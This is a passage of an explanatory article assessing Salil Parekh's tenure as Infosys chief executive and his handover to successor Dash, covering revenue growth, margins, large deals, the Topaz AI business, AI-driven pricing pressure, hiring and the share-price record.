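The 2022 contract stated that Parekh would retire from Infosys at the end of his term. An extension remained possible in principle, but NDTV noted that the company's annual report, published in May 2026, gave no information about one. On 23 July 2026, the board named Dash to succeed him as chief executive. Dash's five-year term begins on 1 April 2027, subject to shareholders' approval, according to Infosys (2026).

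Dash has spent more than three decades at Infosys. When the board chose him, he ran a group of businesses that serve clients in services, utilities, resources and energy. Nilekani said the next chief executive had to be able to transform the company while preserving its values and its customers' trust, and he welcomed the choice of "an internal leader". Dash was living in Los Angeles at the time, though in 2017 Parekh's plan to live in Bengaluru had counted in Parekh's favour.

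Investors wanted to know more about Dash's plans. Business Today's *Infosys CEO* (2026) warned that the shares could stay under pressure until his priorities became clearer.

Parekh remains in charge until 31 March 2027 and is working with Dash on the transition. On 24 August 2026 the board gave Dash's business group to Mitrankur Majumdar so that Dash could spend more time on outside training and on preparing for the job, according to Infosys' *Appointment of Senior Management Personnel* (2026).

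Parekh's last day is 31 March, the end of the fiscal year, and he must still be an employee that day to qualify for the year's performance shares. His stock units can continue to vest, or become his, for 90 days after he retires. He has also agreed not to work for named competitors for six months after leaving.

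## How did Infosys fare under Parekh, and how is the tenure judged?

Infosys nearly doubled its revenue under Parekh, but most of the growth came before 2023. Revenue has since grown by about 3% a year, and between March 2022 and October 2026 the shares lost roughly 40% of their value. Nilekani credits Parekh with turning the company around, but investors worry more about artificial intelligence (AI), which brings Infosys new work but also pushes down its prices.

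### Fast growth until 2023, slow growth since

Infosys had revenue of $10.9 billion in FY18, the fiscal year in which Parekh joined, and its *Business highlights* gives $20.2 billion for FY26. That is an increase of 84%, or just under 8% a year. In Infosys' announcement of his successor in July 2026, Parekh said that revenue had grown from $10 billion to more than $20 billion over his two terms. Doubling in eight years would take growth of about 9% a year.

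| Fiscal year | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth in constant currency | Operating margin | Employees at year-end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FY18 | 10.9 | 5.8% | 24.3% | 204,000 |
| FY19 | 11.8 | 9.0% | 22.8% | 228,000 |
| FY20 | 12.8 | 9.8% | 21.3% | 242,000 |
| FY21 | 13.6 | 5.0% | 24.5% | 260,000 |
| FY22 | 16.3 | 19.7% | 23.0% | 314,000 |
| FY23 | 18.2 | 15.4% | 21.0% | 343,000 |
| FY24 | 18.6 | 1.4% | 20.7% | 317,000 |
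| FY25 | 19.3 | 4.2% | 21.1% | 324,000 |
| FY26 | 20.2 | 3.1% | 20.3% | 329,000 |

Growth picked up in Parekh's first two full years, before the pandemic, and a boom in technology spending followed. Half of the revenue increase since FY18 came in FY22 and FY23, and Infosys (2022) called FY22 its best year for growth in a decade. In dollars, revenue grew by almost 11% a year up to FY23 and by 3.4% a year over the next three years.

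The slowdown affected the whole industry, but Infosys slowed more than TCS and HCLTech, two of its large Indian rivals. From FY18 to FY25 its dollar revenue grew by 8.4% a year, ahead of TCS at 6.8% and about level with HCLTech at 8.5%. In the last two of those years, though, it grew by only about 3% a year, compared with 4% at TCS and almost 5% at HCLTech.

The operating margin also fell. Infosys lowered its margin forecast to 22–24% in Parekh's first year, and since FY24 it has forecast 20–22%. New Indian labour laws exaggerated the drop in FY26 by adding $143 million to what Infosys owed employees in leave and end-of-service payments. Without this cost, the margin would have been 21.0%, according to Infosys' *Revenue crosses $20 billion mark with resilient growth of 3.1%* (2026).

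Until 2023 Infosys grew mostly by hiring, and revenue per employee barely changed, from about $54,000 in FY18 to $53,000 in FY23. By FY26 it had reached $61,000, with 4% fewer employees than at the 2023 peak. AI tools may have contributed, but the sharpest fall in headcount came in FY24, when the boom that Infosys had hired heavily for was ending.

### Cloud work, large contracts and small acquisitions

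Parekh's 2018 strategy succeeded most clearly in its first pillar, expanding newer digital work. This work brought in 25.5% of revenue when he presented the plan. By FY22 the share had reached 57.0%, according to Infosys' annual results. The company named cloud services as one of the main reasons for its growth.

Digital revenue rose from about $2.8 billion to $9.3 billion over those four years, while other revenue fell from about $8.1 billion to $7.0 billion. Clients were partly replacing older services with digital ones. This benefited Infosys as long as digital revenue grew much faster than the rest declined.

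Parekh also pursued large outsourcing contracts, in which a client hands over much of its computing for several years. Infosys signed large deals worth $9.5 billion in FY22, $11.6 billion in FY25 and $14.9 billion in FY26. These totals cover the full length of each contract, so a deal can add little to any one year's revenue. The agreement with the shoe company Crocs, for example, lasts ten years. Many deals also include renewals, which only preserve revenue Infosys already has.

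This helps explain why record deal wins have coincided with poor growth. In October 2023 Infosys announced large deals worth $7.7 billion, its highest quarterly total ever, and on the same day cut its growth forecast for the year to 1.0–2.5%. Infosys' *Highest ever large and mega deal wins with TCV of $7.7 billion* (2023) classed 48% of the total as new business.

Acquisitions mattered less under Parekh than one might have expected from his background. Infosys bought a series of smaller specialists, including the German engineering company in-tech, but nothing close to the size of Capgemini's purchase of iGATE. Most of the price of acquisitions is recorded as goodwill and other intangible assets, and Infosys had only $1.6 billion of these on its balance sheet in March 2026.

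Much of the cash went to shareholders instead. For FY26 alone, Infosys returned more than Rs 37,500 crore, including an Rs 18,000 crore buyback at Rs 1,800 a share. By October 2026 the shares were trading at Rs 1,140, so shareholders who sold in the buyback did much better than those who held on.

### Topaz and the effect of AI on prices

In 2023, Infosys launched Topaz, its AI offering, which combines consulting with software tools and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks). Infosys' *Integrated Annual Report for the Financial Year 2025-26* (2026) counts more than 4,600 AI projects under way and says the company works on AI with 90% of its 200 largest clients. These numbers show wide interest, but the project count doesn't distinguish small trials from large programmes.

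The annual report's account of work for the car rental company Hertz shows more clearly what Infosys does. Hertz relied on old systems written in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960. Infosys used AI models to analyse nearly three million lines of this code, extract the business rules and rebuild them as smaller programs in Java. It expects the modernisation to go "60% faster".

Infosys did this work with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has since announced partnerships with Anthropic and with the AI coding companies Cursor and Cognition. Parekh presents Infosys as an integrator that can work with many suppliers' models (Gandharv, 2026, *Infosys Q2 Earnings*). This spares Infosys the cost of building the most advanced models itself, but rivals can buy many of the same tools, so Infosys has to compete on its knowledge of clients' systems and on price.

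The Hertz project also shows why AI is a problem for IT services companies. A company that charges for engineers' time earns less if the same job takes fewer hours, unless it raises its prices or wins more jobs. Reuters' *India’s Infosys lowers annual revenue growth forecast* (2026) reports that clients are increasingly linking fees to productivity gains instead of hours, and that Indian companies are offering steep discounts. Parekh acknowledged in October 2026 that AI was bringing growth but also contributing to lower prices, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Cuts FY27 Revenue Growth Forecast to 1%-2% as Pricing Pressure Persists* (2026).

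AI revenue is growing fast. It made up more than 5.5% of total revenue in the quarter to March 2026, according to Quartr's *Infosys (INFY) Q4 25/26 (Media) earnings summary* (2026). The share rose to 8.2% in the June quarter and 10.5% in the September quarter. Infosys' *Differentiated AI strategy and a sharp focus on value unlock* (2026) puts the latest quarterly growth at 29%.

The rest of the business is shrinking, however. Between the June and September quarters, AI revenue rose by about $123 million, from about $417 million to $540 million, while total revenue rose by only $63 million. Revenue from everything else therefore fell by about $60 million, or 1.3%. Some of this may be relabelling, if Infosys moves existing contracts into the AI category once its engineers start using AI on them. In that case, both the growth of AI revenue and the decline of the older work are smaller than they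 look.

### What Parekh says about jobs

Parekh said in 2026 that Infosys planned no layoffs and would hire 20,000 graduates in FY27. The company seems to be keeping to the hiring plan. It hired 8,000 graduates in the September quarter, according to Dhruvaraj (2026) in *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%*. Headcount fell by 532 to 328,062 in the June quarter, then rose by 4,480.

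But a company with this much staff turnover can shrink without layoffs. About 12.7% of employees, or roughly 42,000 people, left voluntarily in the year to September 2026. Hiring 20,000 graduates would replace fewer than half of them, so the size of the workforce also depends on how many experienced people Infosys recruits. In FY24 the workforce shrank by 26,000. Attrition was 14.6% in September 2023, so leaving vacancies unfilled could account for that fall.

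The company could therefore keep its promise of no layoffs and still have a smaller workforce. The September increase is mildly encouraging for job seekers, but a single quarter that includes a large intake of graduates is a poor guide to the next few years. Demand for workers would also have to recover, and the company's own forecast gives little reason to expect that soon.

### The forecast for Parekh's last year

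In April 2026 Infosys forecast growth of 1.5–3.5% in constant currency for FY27, Parekh's final year. In July it lowered the top of the range to 3.0%, according to Infosys' *AI Revenues at 8.2% in Q1; Resilient Operating Margin of 21.1%*. Acquisitions accounted for about 1.7 percentage points of the July forecast. Without them, the forecast ranged from a decline of 0.2% to growth of 1.3%.

On 23 October Infosys cut its revenue growth forecast again, to 1–2%. If acquisitions still contribute 1.7 points, the forecast for the existing business ranges from a 0.7% decline to 0.3% growth. Most analysts had expected a smaller cut, to 1.5–2.5%, according to Reuters. Revenue grew by 1.9% in the first half of the year, so the new range implies growth of about 0.1–2.1% in the second half.

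Jayesh Sanghrajka, the chief financial officer, blamed weaker volumes, stronger competition and clients' demands for productivity savings. He also mentioned low spending by retailers and technology companies. In the September quarter, revenue from retail clients fell by 7.7% from a year earlier and revenue from high-tech clients fell by 17.3%. Revenue fell by 1.5% in North America, which still provides more than half the total and where Parekh's record had been one of the arguments for hiring him.

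The loss of pricing power looks like the most serious change. *Infosys Q4 Growth At 4.1%, Margins Steady At 20.9%* (Dias, 2026) attributes FY26 growth to higher prices, with volumes largely flat. By October both prices and volumes were under pressure.

Other figures in the same results were better. Infosys signed large deals worth $5.2 billion, up from $3.1 billion a year earlier. One was worth more than $2 billion, and Infosys classed 62% of the total as new business. Revenue in Europe grew by 4.6%. The operating margin held at 21.0%, so cost cuts have offset the lower prices up to now. Dash may benefit from these contracts more than Parekh does.

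### Praise and criticism

Nilekani called Parekh "instrumental in the turnaround of the company" when he announced the succession, and credited him with making Infosys a leader in digital services and laying the foundation for its AI strategy. Nilekani was partly judging his own decisions, since as chairman he had helped choose Parekh and led the board that reappointed him. Still, his claim about the turnaround is well supported. Growth rose from 5.8% to almost 10% within two years, before the pandemic boom, and the company's feud with its founders ended. His claim about AI is much harder to judge while the older business is shrinking.

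Business magazines have given Parekh awards, and his Infosys profile mentions "several awards as a leading CEO" without naming them. Such awards tend to follow growth and share prices, so they add little to the financial record. The profile also describes Infosys as leading in client satisfaction and employee engagement. *Delivering value*, a chapter of Infosys' annual report, gives employee satisfaction scores of 80% for FY24, 77% for FY25 and 79% for FY26. The scores are steady, but they don't establish a lead without rivals' results for comparison.

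Analysts and other critics point mainly to slow growth and the weak share price. Parekh has blamed wars, interest rates and tariffs for making large clients cautious, but TCS and HCLTech faced the same pressures and grew faster after FY23. In October 2026, shares in both rivals surged after they reported rising AI revenue, Reuters wrote, while Infosys shares fell by as much as 4% on the first trading day after its results before recovering most of the loss.

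Infosys has also lost senior executives to its competitors. Ravi Kumar S, a president, left in October 2022 and is now chief executive of Cognizant. Mohit Joshi, another president, left the following year to lead Tech Mahindra. Infosys lost two plausible successors to Parekh, along with their knowledge of its clients, but it had probably trained them well if they could go on to run its rivals. Parekh said in July 2026 that he had built "a strong leadership team", and the board found its next chief executive inside the company.

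The disputes over trainees did more damage to Infosys's reputation as an employer. Some graduates offered jobs during the boom waited about two years to start work. In February 2025 Infosys dismissed several hundred trainees at its Mysuru campus after they failed internal tests, and NITES, an Indian IT workers' group, complained to the government. Infosys replied that trainees get three attempts to pass, and that this rule is mentioned in their contracts and has applied for more than two decades. The reply answers the charge that Infosys broke its word to those who failed, but doesn't explain why it made offers so far ahead of its needs. The long wait probably resulted from hiring for growth that didn't arrive.

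### "Longest-serving" and "top decile"

Parekh is the longest-serving chief executive of Infosys who was not a founder, as admirers often point out, but the only other non-founder to hold the post permanently was Sikka, who lasted three years. A comparison with the founders is more flattering, because by the time he leaves, Parekh will have served longer than any of them except Murthy, who ran Infosys for its first two decades.

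Infosys also places itself "in the top decile of shareholder return during his tenure" in its profile of Parekh, without naming the comparison companies or the dates. When the board reappointed him, it cited a 314% return up to March 2022, and the top-decile claim would have been easy to defend at that date.

The return is much lower now. A 314% return had turned Rs 100 invested in January 2018 into Rs 414 by March 2022. The share price has since dropped from roughly Rs 1,900 to the Rs 1,140 reported on 26 October 2026 in Free Press Journal's *Infosys Shares Fall 4% After Q2 Results*. That drop alone would reduce the investment to about Rs 248. Adding the dividends for FY24 to FY26, which came to Rs 137 a share, raises it to around Rs 278. The total return is therefore about 180%, or roughly 12% a year, and slightly more if the dividends omitted here are included.

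A return of 12% a year is respectable, and it could still rank highly among IT services companies if the others have fallen as far. But the "top decile" claim is hard to accept without knowing which companies Infosys was compared with. Infosys has also done worse than the Indian market recently. Its shares fell by 30% in 2026 up to late October, while the Nifty 50 index fell by 13.5%.

The share price fell mostly because investors lowered their expectations. Profit in rupees grew by a third between FY22 and FY26, though by only 12% in dollars because the rupee weakened. Over the same period, Infosys's market value dropped from 36 times its annual profit to 17. The pandemic's boost to the share price has almost entirely gone. Since May 2018, early in Parekh's tenure, the price has risen by about 90%, close to the 84% increase in annual profit from FY18 to FY26.
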